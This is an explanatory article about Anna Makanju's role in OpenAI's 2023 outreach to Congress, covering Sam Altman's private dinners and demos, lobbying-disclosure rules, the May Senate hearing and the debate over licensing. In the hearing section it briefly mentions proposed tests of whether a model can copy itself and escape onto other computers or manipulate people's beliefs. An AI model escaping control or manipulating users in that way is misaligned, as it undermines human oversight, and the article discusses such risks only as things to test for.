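# Anna Makanju and OpenAI's 2023 outreach to the US Congress

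## Anna Makanju and OpenAI's policy team before the hearing

Anna Makanju, a lawyer and former foreign-policy official, led the policy team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in the first half of 2023. During those months Sam Altman, its chief executive, repeatedly went to Washington to talk to lawmakers about artificial intelligence, and press profiles have since credited Makanju with organising the campaign. Altman demonstrated ChatGPT over meals and briefed legislators in private. On 16 May he testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law and asked senators to regulate his industry. By early June he had discussed artificial intelligence with at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023).

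The Times noted that the heads of Google, Amazon and Meta had testified to Congress in recent years only after lawmakers threatened them with subpoenas and public embarrassment, whereas Altman sought meetings and welcomed the chance to appear. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Judiciary subcommittee, called Altman "willing, able and eager". Altman also asked for more regulation, which GZERO Media's *Altman to Congress*, a comment from the week of the hearing, described as rare for the head of a cutting-edge technology firm.

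### Makanju's career and titles

Makanju worked in diplomacy and defence before moving to technology. She graduated from Stanford Law School in 2004, clerked at international criminal tribunals and a US appeals court, and worked as an organiser on Barack Obama's first presidential campaign. She then spent eight years in the Obama administration, according to the Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju*. She began at the Pentagon, working on the states of the former Yugoslavia, and rose to chief of staff for European and NATO policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Anna Makanju*, a July 2025 alumni-magazine profile. She was also director for Russia at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, and an adviser at the US mission to the United Nations. As special adviser to Vice President Joe Biden, she worked on the Cyprus peace process and the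 war in Ukraine.

Makanju left government when the administration changed in 2017. Her first job in the industry was at SpaceX, where she worked on widening access to its satellite internet service, Starlink. In 2018 she moved to Facebook to set policy on election interference and content regulation. That job is the most relevant to OpenAI's work in 2023, because it involved some of the problems that had soured relations between Congress and the social media companies, and OpenAI told the Times that it wanted to learn from the industry's past mistakes.

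She joined OpenAI in September 2021, according to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, which fits the Stanford profile. She started as head of public policy, then became vice president of global affairs and later vice president of global impact. The Times still used the first title on 7 June 2023, three weeks after the Senate hearing. The second appears by 20 September 2023 in *Makanju featured in Fast Company on generative AI technology* (Makanju, 2023), a notice under her own byline at the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy institute where she was a nonresident fellow. She was therefore probably promoted over the summer, and was probably still head of public policy at the time of the hearing.

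### A small team with outside help

OpenAI's global affairs team, which Makanju ran, had three members at the start of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bolsters Lobbying Arm Amid Regulatory Pressure*, which relayed a Financial Times report of June 2024. In June 2023 the Times described Makanju as leading five policy experts. The two newspapers may have counted the team differently, but either figure is small for a company whose chief executive was meeting a large part of Congress. By June 2024 the team had 35 members, and OpenAI wanted 50 by the end of the year.

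Group meals made it manageable for Altman to meet so many lawmakers. He met more than 20 at one breakfast, 60 House members at one dinner and more than a dozen senators at another. Even if some came twice, these three meals account for most of the 100 lawmakers.

OpenAI also seems to have had no employee whose main job was dealing with Congress. Chan Park joined as head of US policy and partnerships only in October 2023. He had spent eight years on Capitol Hill, where he was an attorney on the Senate Judiciary Committee, and had then lobbied for Microsoft. In mid-November the company was still advertising for a US congressional lead, as Oprysko, Fuchs and colleagues reported in *OpenAI registers to lobby* (2023), an edition of Politico's lobbying newsletter.

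DLA Piper, a law firm that also lobbies, was working with OpenAI by the spring of 2023, when it was helping Altman prepare for his Senate hearing, Oprysko and colleagues wrote, citing earlier reporting by their colleague Brendan Bordelon. The firm had people who knew the Senate's work on AI well, including Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate's AI Working Group, who had advised Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. Politico attributed the coaching to the firm, not to Samp by name.

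Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, also helped. Its president, Brad Smith, told the Times that he and Altman gave each other feedback on draft memos and blog posts. The two companies coordinated their messages before a White House meeting in early May.

### Why none of this was registered lobbying

The Times called Altman's campaign a "lobbying blitz", and it was one in the ordinary sense of the term. Registered lobbying is a narrower category, covering paid contact with federal officials that must be disclosed once it passes limits set in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. OpenAI reported no lobbying of Congress under the Act until October 2023.

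The tests appear in the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). A person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if all of these hold:

- The client pays the person, as an employee or as a hired outsider.
- The person makes more than one "lobbying contact", meaning a communication on the client's behalf with a covered official about matters such as legislation. Members of Congress, their staff, the president and the vice president are all covered.
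- Lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of the person's working time for that client over any three-month period. Preparation, research and planning for contacts count towards the 20 percent.

Once somebody meets the tests, the employer or lobbying firm has 45 days to register and must then file quarterly reports. Since January 2025, organisations have been exempt if they spend no more than $16,000 a quarter on their own lobbying, and lobbying firms have been exempt for any client that brings in no more than $3,500 a quarter. The limits rise with inflation every four years, so they were a little lower in 2023. They seldom matter for a company with its own staff, because the pay of anyone who qualifies as a lobbyist will almost always exceed them, according to the law firm Covington (2021). In practice, the 20 percent test usually determines whether such a company must register.

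Altman clearly had more than one contact. But a fifth of a three-month period is about 13 working days, and for that spring the Times listed one Washington trip in early May and two days of appearances there in the middle of the month. He could have spent several more days preparing and stayed under the threshold. Makanju's position is harder to judge because policy was her whole job, but her work also extended well beyond Washington, and time spent on foreign governments does not count. A company with no registered lobbyists does not have to publish how its staff divide their time.

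Formal testimony is not a lobbying contact and does not count towards the 20 percent threshold, according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025). However, the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House say that an exempt communication becomes lobbying activity if it supports other contacts that are lobbying. A law firm can therefore coach a witness for a hearing without registering, as long as its own people are not also approaching Congress for the client. That would explain how DLA Piper could work for OpenAI in the spring and register only in the autumn.

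The first registrations became public on 17 November 2023, the day OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman. They listed Samp and Steven Phillips of DLA Piper as lobbying for OpenAI from 2 October, and Park as its in-house lobbyist from 3 October. OpenAI's 45-day deadline for registering Park expired the same day. In December, Bloomberg Law confirmed from the disclosures that OpenAI had reported no lobbying of Congress before the fourth quarter. The register, the usual public source for the names, issues and sums involved in corporate influence, therefore has no record of OpenAI's outreach from January to June, when its access to Congress grew fastest. This gap is not evidence of a breach.

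### An approach older than Makanju's job

Makanju explained the campaign to the Times in June 2023: "We don't want this to be like previous technological revolutions." She added that Altman knew the period was important and tried to "say yes to as many of these kinds of meetings as possible". Her phrasing suggests that Altman was accepting invitations, while the Times reported that he had initiated meetings himself. Both are likely true, since lawmakers hosted several of the events and were eager to see the technology.

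She also told the newspaper that Altman had long thought it better to engage with regulators early. She had worked for him for less than two years at that point, but a blog post he wrote in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, supports her account. In it, he wrote that governments should regulate the most powerful AI tools. He argued that, in an ideal world, regulation "would slow down the bad guys and speed up ...".

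Her other example is weaker. Makanju said that OpenAI's 2018 mission statement, which promised to prioritise safety, implied a role for regulators, but a company can promise safety and mean its own testing. BusinessDay lists collaboration with other research and policy institutions among the principles she emphasises at OpenAI. This is closer to her point but still falls well short of inviting regulation.

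The most telling precedent came in 2021, when OpenAI released DALL-E, a tool that makes images from written descriptions, and sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to show it to lawmakers. The Times gave no month for the demonstration, but DALL-E was already public by 24 March 2021, when Sutskever was due to speak at a conference session on how OpenAI's technology had moved from writing text to "creating images from text requests", in the words of MIT Technology Review's *Leading Labs* (2021). If the demonstration accompanied the release, as the Times's wording indicates, it took place months before Makanju joined in September.

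OpenAI was also looking for political expertise that spring. On 3 May 2021 it announced that Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, had joined its board, and explained that its goal required "expertise in public policy as well as technology" (OpenAI, 2021). So OpenAI already had the idea of going to lawmakers early with a working product when Makanju joined. By 2023 the scale had changed, and the chief executive had taken over the demonstrations from the chief scientist.

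### Who designed the campaign?

Two profiles presented Makanju as the person behind OpenAI's outreach. Fast Company published Issie Lapowsky's "How Anna Makanju orchestrated OpenAI's political charm offensive" on 11 September 2023, and the Washington Post published Cat Zakrzewski's "Meet the woman who transformed Sam Altman into the avatar of AI" on 9 January 2024. The first headline credits her with organising a campaign, which is roughly a head of public policy's job. It is much harder to establish that she made Altman's public reputation, as the second headline claims.

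Later coverage adds less support for the Post's claim than its volume suggests. A week after the Post profile, BusinessDay made a similar claim, calling Makanju "pivotal" in turning Altman from a start-up darling into the industry's ambassador, but gave no example of a decision she had made. It also described her as "leading the company's policy and engagement strategy", the same words as in her Obama Foundation biography.

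In *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a 2026 article for the newsletter Transformer, Lapowsky wrote that Makanju was "largely responsible" for leading the company's educational road show and charm offensive after ChatGPT's launch. This is the clearest statement of her role by a reporter who has covered it closely, but Lapowsky also wrote the Fast Company profile, so it is not independent confirmation. The article is mainly about Chris Lehane, the political strategist who replaced Makanju in 2024, and the contrast with his combative style may flatter her. A former Biden administration official quoted in the article considered her "a straight shooter". A former Obama administration official who now works on AI policy recalled that she was "trying to help get OpenAI an audience with people". Neither described her as having conceived the strategy.

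Politico's reporting on DLA Piper counts mainly against the larger claim. The law firm helped Altman prepare for the Senate hearing, which did more than any private dinner to establish his image as the executive who wanted rules. Makanju sat behind him as he testified. The newsletter doesn't rule out that she hired the firm or directed its work, and either would be normal for someone in her post. But the campaign did not have a single designer, because it drew on outside counsel and Microsoft's president and followed a conviction Altman had published six years before she arrived.

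The evidence supports calling Makanju the manager of the outreach, and probably the person most responsible for running it day to day, but not its originator. She told the Times that the approach came from Altman. Policy chiefs tend to credit their bosses, so her statement alone is weak evidence, but the dates support it.

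## Private demonstrations, briefings and dinners for lawmakers

The campaign that Makanju managed reached Washington in late January 2023, about eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Altman spent several days there meeting lawmakers in private. He wanted to head off misconceptions about ChatGPT and explained both its uses and its limits, according to people familiar with the meetings cited in Semafor's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023). He also told policymakers that OpenAI was on the path to artificial general intelligence, AI that can think and understand at the level of the human brain.

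Altman also spoke that month at a breakfast that the Aspen Institute, a policy nonprofit, organised for members of Congress. The breakfast was off the record, but The New York Times learned that he took questions and previewed GPT-4, which he said had better security features. OpenAI announced the model publicly on 14 March. The newspaper also mentioned a ChatGPT demonstration at a breakfast with more than 20 lawmakers in the Capitol. This was probably the same event, though the Times did not say so.

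In March Altman met Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. He told Lieu that AI could have a devastating effect on labour and cut the working week from five days to one. Lieu, who called Altman "very direct", already favoured regulation before they met. By late January he had argued in a newspaper essay for a dedicated agency to police AI, Semafor noted. The meeting may help to explain why Lieu hosted Altman in May.

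Altman returned to Washington in early May for a White House meeting with Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of Microsoft, Google and the AI developer Anthropic. President Biden joined briefly, according to CNN (2023). On the same trip Altman talked privately with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, about ideas for regulation and about China's development of AI. Schumer was drafting a framework for AI legislation at the time. Elon Musk had also visited him to discuss AI in April.

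### The House dinner on 15 May

Lieu and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, hosted the largest private event, a buffet dinner at the Capitol on the Monday night before the Senate hearing. Both were vice chairs of their parties' groups in the House. The invitation described a closed-door event for members only, according to NBC News' *House members to host bipartisan dinner with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Lieu said the aim was to "educate members". Johnson spoke of AI's "unprecedented threat" to humanity and the need for Congress to act before it was too late.

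Altman demonstrated ChatGPT live on a big screen, typing in prompts. He asked it to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, and then a speech for Johnson to introduce it. Lieu, who described the prompts to the Times, found the answers convincing and said they drew chuckles and raised eyebrows.

Congress regularly names post offices, using short bills in a standard form, and the speeches that go with them are just as formulaic. ChatGPT was therefore likely to do the task well, and a mistake would have harmed nobody. Members could immediately see how the tool might do work familiar to them and their staff, but they would have learned much less about its reliability on questions where the right answer is hard to check. Altman also showed other uses, according to CNN, but Lieu's is the only detailed account of what Altman typed.

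Axios reported that lawmakers questioned Altman for more than two hours that evening, while the Times reported that the whole session, including the demonstration, lasted two and a half. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes Silicon Valley, said Altman had described AI as a tool that could help "with tasks, not jobs", and not as a "creature". Khanna thought Altman's most helpful contribution was "ramping down the hype".

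That message was much calmer than the one Lieu heard in March. The two are compatible, because a tool that takes over enough tasks could still leave people with one day of work a week, but a guest who heard only the dinner version would have left less worried about jobs. Altman was blunter in public the next day, when he told senators that AI might "entirely automate away some jobs".

Published head counts differ slightly. Lieu said before the dinner that more than 50 lawmakers had accepted. Afterwards CNN reported that more than 60 had attended, split roughly evenly between the parties. CNN's *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* (Fung 2023) gives "roughly 60", Axios "around 60" and the Times 60. Lieu's is the only figure from a named participant, but it counts acceptances rather than attendance. CNN also quoted an anonymous person in the room, but only on the mood (members were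 "riveted"). About 60 is a safe estimate, or one in seven members of the House.

### Private events after the hearing

Altman testified the next morning, and then had three more engagements with lawmakers:

- **Senate Intelligence Committee.** He briefed the committee on AI's security risks after the three-hour hearing.
- **House members.** Axios reported that he was due to brief House members, including their leaders, later in the day. CNBC (2023) described an afternoon speaking event attended by Kevin McCarthy, then Speaker of the House, which was probably the same occasion.
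- **Warner's dinner.** Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, hosted Altman that evening at the Harvest Tide Steakhouse on Capitol Hill. More than a dozen other senators came. Warner later told the Times that he had "a lot of respect for Sam".

The Times also mentioned a briefing on ChatGPT that month for dozens of members of the Senate Intelligence Committee and the House AI Caucus. This may have been a separate event, or the Times may have been loosely describing the two daytime briefings. Reporters did not quote Altman from any of the three events, so all three were probably closed to the press.

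### How Altman reached 100 members

The Times attributed its count of at least 100 members to lawmakers and the Biden administration and published no list of names. The count excludes Harris and the cabinet members Altman met. One of the two May dinners was for House members and the other was for senators, so the guests didn't overlap. Altman therefore met at least 74 members over two consecutive evenings (60 House members, Warner and at least 13 other senators), about three quarters of the hundred.

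The others could easily have come from the January breakfast, the daytime briefings and individual meetings such as the one with Schumer. The true total may be well above 100 if most of the "dozens" at the ChatGPT briefing had not attended the other events. Even 100 is nearly a fifth of Congress. Most of them, though, "discussed" AI with Altman by sitting in a room where he answered questions, and only a few are known to have spoken with him alone.

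### What the private format achieved

The House dinner gave members a long evening away from cameras, which made it easier to ask elementary questions without embarrassment. At a hearing, each senator has a few minutes to question a witness on camera. Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who co-chaired the AI Caucus, told Axios after the dinner that members were "learning a great deal" from Altman and that there was nothing "menacing" about him.

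Because the dinner was private, it is also hard to judge how guests responded to him. The public accounts come from one of the hosts, guests who liked what they heard and an anonymous attendee who was just as positive, while members who were bored or unconvinced had little reason to talk to reporters.

Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that advocates regulation of AI, argued that Altman's friendly treatment at the hearing showed how effective intimate events like the dinner had been. The dinner took place the evening before the hearing, but it was for House members and senators ran the hearing, so it cannot have had much direct effect on the people who questioned him. Warner's dinner for senators came after the hearing. Altman's earlier meetings could have won over some of the panel, and senators may have heard about the House dinner from colleagues.

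The contact with Johnson lasted longer. He became Speaker in October 2023, and Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, US House Speaker Mike Johnson discuss AI's risk* (2024) reports that he and Altman met at the Capitol the following January to discuss AI's risks. Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework* reports that Altman was due to meet him again in June 2026, along with Schumer and the House minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries. The dinner probably had little to do with these later meetings, because by 2024 any Speaker would have met with the head of OpenAI.

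Makanju's part in the individual meetings is mostly unknown. Reports in the Times, Semafor, CNN and Axios do not mention her attending any of them. She may well not have attended the 15 May dinner, since it was for members only. It is also unclear who approached the hosts, chose the post office prompts and prepared Altman for questions. Her team would normally do such work, though DLA Piper was also advising Altman on how to "charm lawmakers", according to Politico's *The law firm acting as OpenAI’s sherpa in Washington*.

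### Should companies teach legislators?

West mainly objected to the idea that Congress needs the industry to explain AI. She said executives such as Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief, were encouraging the belief that the technology is too difficult for lawmakers to understand. If lawmakers accept this, they will rely on the companies to tell them which problems are real and which rules are workable. West called it "a convenient narrative" that moves accountability from the people the public gave it to "into the hands of the industry that is benefiting".

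Other critics focused on the dinner itself. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Fung that it was "very very bad" for a chief executive to present "a magic show to the regulators" just before a hearing on how to regulate his sector. Safiya Umoja Noble, a UCLA professor who studies bias in search engines, said the guests seemed "deeply influenced to appreciate his product". Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, pointed to the conflict of interest, telling the Times that Altman was "not only an expert, he's a stakeholder".

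These objections apply even if everything Altman said was true. Someone who explains a technology chooses which examples to show and which risks to emphasize. Altman showed House members a post office bill. Noble or Bender would probably have started with discrimination or fabricated answers, and the same members might have left with a different list of problems to solve.

The meetings can be defended on the grounds that Congress needed to learn about AI and that companies were only some of its teachers. Few members had any technical expertise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023), and The New Republic's *Congress Is Racing to Catch Up With Artificial Intelligence* reported that policymakers themselves admitted they had much to learn. It made sense for them to hear from the maker of the best-known product.

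Academics and officials also briefed lawmakers on AI that spring, Goba reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* (2023). In April, House leaders invited every member to a briefing by two MIT professors, Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Madry, which members described as an "AI 101 course". Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, called it "a good description of the complexities of AI processing". McCarthy had taken members to MIT for a crash course the year before. In early May, about a dozen senators heard from Arati Prabhakar, the White House science and technology adviser. The AI Caucus also held its own briefings.

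Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told CNBC that lawmakers had chosen to ground their discussions in corporate interests and could have asked the companies last. Her argument is weaker for the House, at least, where leaders had turned to university researchers before they brought in Altman in May. Some critics also acknowledged that they or their peers had talked to the government about AI, though with less press attention and perhaps without an event as large as the dinner.

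West's concern about dependence is harder to dismiss, because independent teachers were scarce and the companies could hire them. Madry joined OpenAI later in 2023 to lead a team assessing dangerous capabilities. By September 2024 lawmakers were relying on industry lobbyists because universities, think tanks and nonprofits were struggling to keep up with the technology, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Even when an MIT professor can explain how language models work, only the developer can show lawmakers an unreleased model, as Altman did in January 2023.

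Such briefings have since become routine. OpenAI held several with Senate and House committees in one week of April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Members of Congress can hardly oversee unreleased models without them, but nothing requires the companies' explanations to stay private. In August 2026, a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) urged Johnson, who co-hosted the 2023 dinner, to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies.

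## The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 and the request to be regulated

Altman testified under oath and on camera the morning after the House dinner. Senator Blumenthal presided, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, the subcommittee's senior member from the minority party. Blumenthal called the hearing the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written.

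The other two witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of AI hype. That spring Marcus had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Makanju sat behind Altman and did not speak. When Altman said he did not know SoundExchange, which collects royalties for musicians, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, replied, "You've got your team behind you. Get back to me on that."

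### An agency, tests and audits

In his opening statement Altman said only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. He was more definite when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded three proposals from Altman:

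1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It could take a licence away and would enforce safety standards.
2. The standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
3. Independent experts would audit models against the standards, in addition to any checks by the company and the agency.

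The scheme depends on where the threshold lies. When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked for a definition, Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought harder to write but more accurate. Ossoff pressed him for examples, and Altman named the ability to manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

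The first example is hard to reconcile with Altman's other answers. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was not for "what these models are capable of today" but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence. Yet he had already told Hawley that models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Marcus cited a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed users' views. If the example were taken literally, GPT-4 might already have needed a licence. Altman was improvising, and Ossoff had reminded him that he was not making law. But five weeks later Altman still described the definition of such models as an open question.

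Altman did not support a pause. He told Hawley that the open letter was framed wrongly and that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed waiting period. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. By his account, the pause the letter proposed would hardly have delayed OpenAI's next major model.

### The more cautious written version

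Altman's written request was weaker than his spoken one. Near the end of a long account of OpenAI's products and safety work in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", with incentives for companies to comply. Altman (2023) returned to the subject on 22 June in *Questions for the Record*, his answers to senators' follow-up questions.

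| | Written testimony | Spoken testimony | Answers of 22 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of control | Licensing or registration | Licences that an agency can withdraw | Registration, disclosure and licensing |
| Who would run it | No agency named | A new US agency | No agency named |
| Models covered | Those above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" | Those above a threshold of capability or computing power | "Future generations" of the most capable models |
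| Checks before release | Internal and external testing | Mandatory tests and independent audits | Risk assessments by the licensee |

Altman's written testimony suggested licensing or registration. A company that registers a model tells the government about it, while a company that needs a licence must wait for permission. Congress could therefore have followed his suggestion by passing a registration law that gave the government no power to stop a release.

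Marcus called for a US agency before Altman did, telling Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, that the country probably needed a "Cabinet-level organization" for AI. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, then asked Altman whether an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" should oversee his work. Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic about that", and he later put an agency at the top of his list for Kennedy. He probably went further in speech than in writing partly because senators invited him to.

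The licensing idea predated the hearing. After the White House meeting in early May, OpenAI drafted an internal memo that supported government licences for anyone developing advanced AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Internal Policy Memo Shows How OpenAI Is Willing to Be Regulated* (2023).

Altman was less committed on international rules. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, and Tech Brew's *OpenAI CEO to Congress* reported that he had suggested a new international agency, but he told Graham that the answer "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as there were controls with global effect.

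### Smaller developers, liability and labels

Altman said several times that strict rules should not hold back small companies, independent researchers or open-source projects. He told Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that "the regulatory pressure should be on us", on Google and on the few other leaders. He warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. But he thought people could still "cause great harm with a smaller model", so some rules might have to apply to everyone.

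Altman was vaguer about liability. Several senators regretted Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming this protection and that companies should have "clear responsibility". But when Graham asked whether somebody harmed by ChatGPT could sue, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise. Hawley later proposed a federal right to sue AI companies, and Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue.

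In his June answers, Altman proposed that users, AI companies and the businesses that build on their models should share responsibility. He thought the law should consider whether a user had ignored a developer's rules, and he warned that overly strict liability could lead companies to restrict what their systems offer. In a later lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, OpenAI's lawyers argued that his misuse of ChatGPT caused his death, Lapowsky reported.

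Blumenthal suggested that independent laboratories could issue scorecards for AI, similar to nutrition labels on food, and Altman called this "a great idea". Marcus agreed but pointed out that a model can do well on a test because its training data contained the answers, so nobody can interpret the score without knowing what was in the data. He complained that outsiders did not know what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, and Altman did not offer to disclose this.

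### How Altman made his case

Altman admitted that AI could do serious harm, but only after some prodding. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in reply. Marcus then told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". This was unusually frank for a chief executive, but he still did not name a particular harm.

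Altman was much more specific about benefits. His written testimony described a tutoring project at Khan Academy, a research tool at Morgan Stanley and a pool installer with dyslexia who believed that an AI email assistant had helped him win a $260,000 contract. He said the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks". Together with his warnings, this statement placed most of the danger in future models, which were also the models he wanted licensed. Marcus gave more weight to present harms, such as a chatbot's false accusation of sexual harassment against a law professor.

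The senators brought up social media. Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment" on social media and now had to act on AI before the threats became real. When Durbin said he was not sure he was happy with how online platforms had turned out, Altman replied, "Me, either." But Altman argued that AI needed a different response. He said that OpenAI did not depend on advertising and was so short of chips that it would prefer people to use its products less. He answered "I wouldn't say never" when Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked if OpenAI would ever sell advertisements.

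Fung thought Altman was offering lawmakers "a shot at redemption" for their failure on social media, which explains the friendly mood better than Altman's manner alone. Most company witnesses ask Congress to hold back, but Altman agreed with senators that they had acted too late before and offered to help them do better. He told Durbin he would "love to collaborate" on liability, and he promised Kennedy's office a list of safety tests. This help was useful to Congress and would also have given OpenAI an early say in the details.

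### How the senators responded

Durbin could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman replied, to laughter, "I love my current job", and offered to recommend other people. When Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman said he earned enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI.

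Kennedy was at least half joking, but the offer of recommendations seems to have been serious. Having one of the main companies it licensed suggest who should lead the agency would have been an awkward start for a regulator.

Some of the goodwill predated the hearing. Booker, who kept calling Altman "Sam", recalled "when I sat down with you first" and mentioned their conversations. Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting senators "privately". These remarks give some support to Sarah West's argument that private contact had softened the questioning. But Marcus, who had sat close to Altman only once before, also vouched for his sincerity.

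Several senators were tougher. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said ChatGPT had invented an address for a polling place. Ossoff warned that the panel would "look very harshly" on technology that harmed children. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, said companies would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

Hawley doubted that an agency would work because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", so he wanted to let people sue. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), a press release from the same day, put company liability in its headline. In June, Hawley told The New York Times that Altman "does seem different" but that people should not be "too laudatory of his company just yet".

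### IBM's alternative

Montgomery favored regulating particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself", according to her prepared remarks, quoted by O'Brien (2023) in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*. Under this approach, which IBM calls "precision regulation", Congress would define high-risk uses in law and set the strictest rules for them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with AI, and for high-risk uses they would also have to assess the effects and test for bias. For example, a bank that used AI to decide on loans would have to show how the system performed, regardless of who had built the underlying model.

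IBM's Christina Montgomery saw no need for a new agency, because existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and could act on current harms immediately. Senator Graham said he could not understand this position on "the most transformative technology maybe ever". Montgomery conceded that some AI tools might need a licence, and she later agreed with Senator Booker that she could envision a specialised agency. IBM's position was therefore closer to OpenAI's than Graham's reaction suggested.

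Rules for specific uses of AI work best when the setting is known in advance, as in lending or hiring. Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes general-purpose systems hard to classify by use. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, added that existing regulators were short of money and legal powers.

The safety case for a capability threshold is strongest for dangers that no rule on approved uses would prevent. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon will ignore rules for banks and hospitals, but testing a model before release could reveal that it would help them. Altman noted that companies already need licences in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The comparison is imperfect because regulators in those industries have established tests, whereas Altman wrote that standard evaluations for dangerous AI capabilities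 were still being researched.

### Would licensing favour large companies?

Marietje Schaake, the Stanford fellow who called Altman a stakeholder, also argued that his proposals on licensing and testing could benefit established companies like OpenAI. Marcus had raised the same danger at the hearing, calling it regulatory capture. He feared that officials would appear to act while in practice "we just keep out the little players". By July smaller companies and researchers were making similar complaints, according to Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023). By then Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had also proposed an agency to license "highly capable" models.

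The same rule can affect two developers differently. Suppose (the figures are invented) that anyone with a model above the threshold must spend $5 million on tests and an audit, then wait six months for a licence.

- A large laboratory has $10 billion and already sells older models. The tests cost 0.05 percent of its funds, and it keeps earning while it waits. If it already tests its models for as long as OpenAI tested GPT-4, which was more than six months, the rule may not delay it much.
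- A start-up has $30 million, nothing on sale and running costs of $2 million a month. The tests and the six-month wait cost it $17 million, or 57 percent of its funds, before it can earn anything.

Under Altman's exemption, a start-up whose model falls below the threshold pays nothing, while the large laboratory still needs a licence, which gives the start-up a slight advantage. But the exemption depends on the model, not the size of the company, so a start-up that builds a model above the threshold pays the full amount. The rule is therefore hardest on small companies that try to compete directly with the leaders.

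Few such companies existed in 2023. Altman told Booker that the number of developers able to train the most advanced models would stay small because of the resources required. However, as training became cheaper, more start-ups would pass a fixed threshold. The proposal in Altman's June answers would avoid some of this problem, because he wanted licensing for models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". A start-up that only matched the previous year's best models might then be exempt.

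If licensing depended on computing power, a start-up could calculate before training whether it needed a licence. Under the capability test that Altman preferred, it might have to pay for some of the evaluations just to show that it did not need one.

Schaake's argument is therefore convincing for direct competitors but much weaker for the many start-ups that build smaller models or use other companies' models. It does not justify exempting every small company, since a start-up's model can also be dangerous. Congress could instead have paid for small companies' audits or set short deadlines for decisions.

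Altman's proposals are consistent both with concern about dangerous models and with a wish to keep out rivals, so they do not show his motive. Marcus, who had no leading AI laboratory to protect, also wanted developers to make a safety case before they got a licence, as drug companies do. According to Lapowsky, Altman has since walked back his support for licensing, but that does not show what he believed in May 2023.

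## What the outreach changed in Washington

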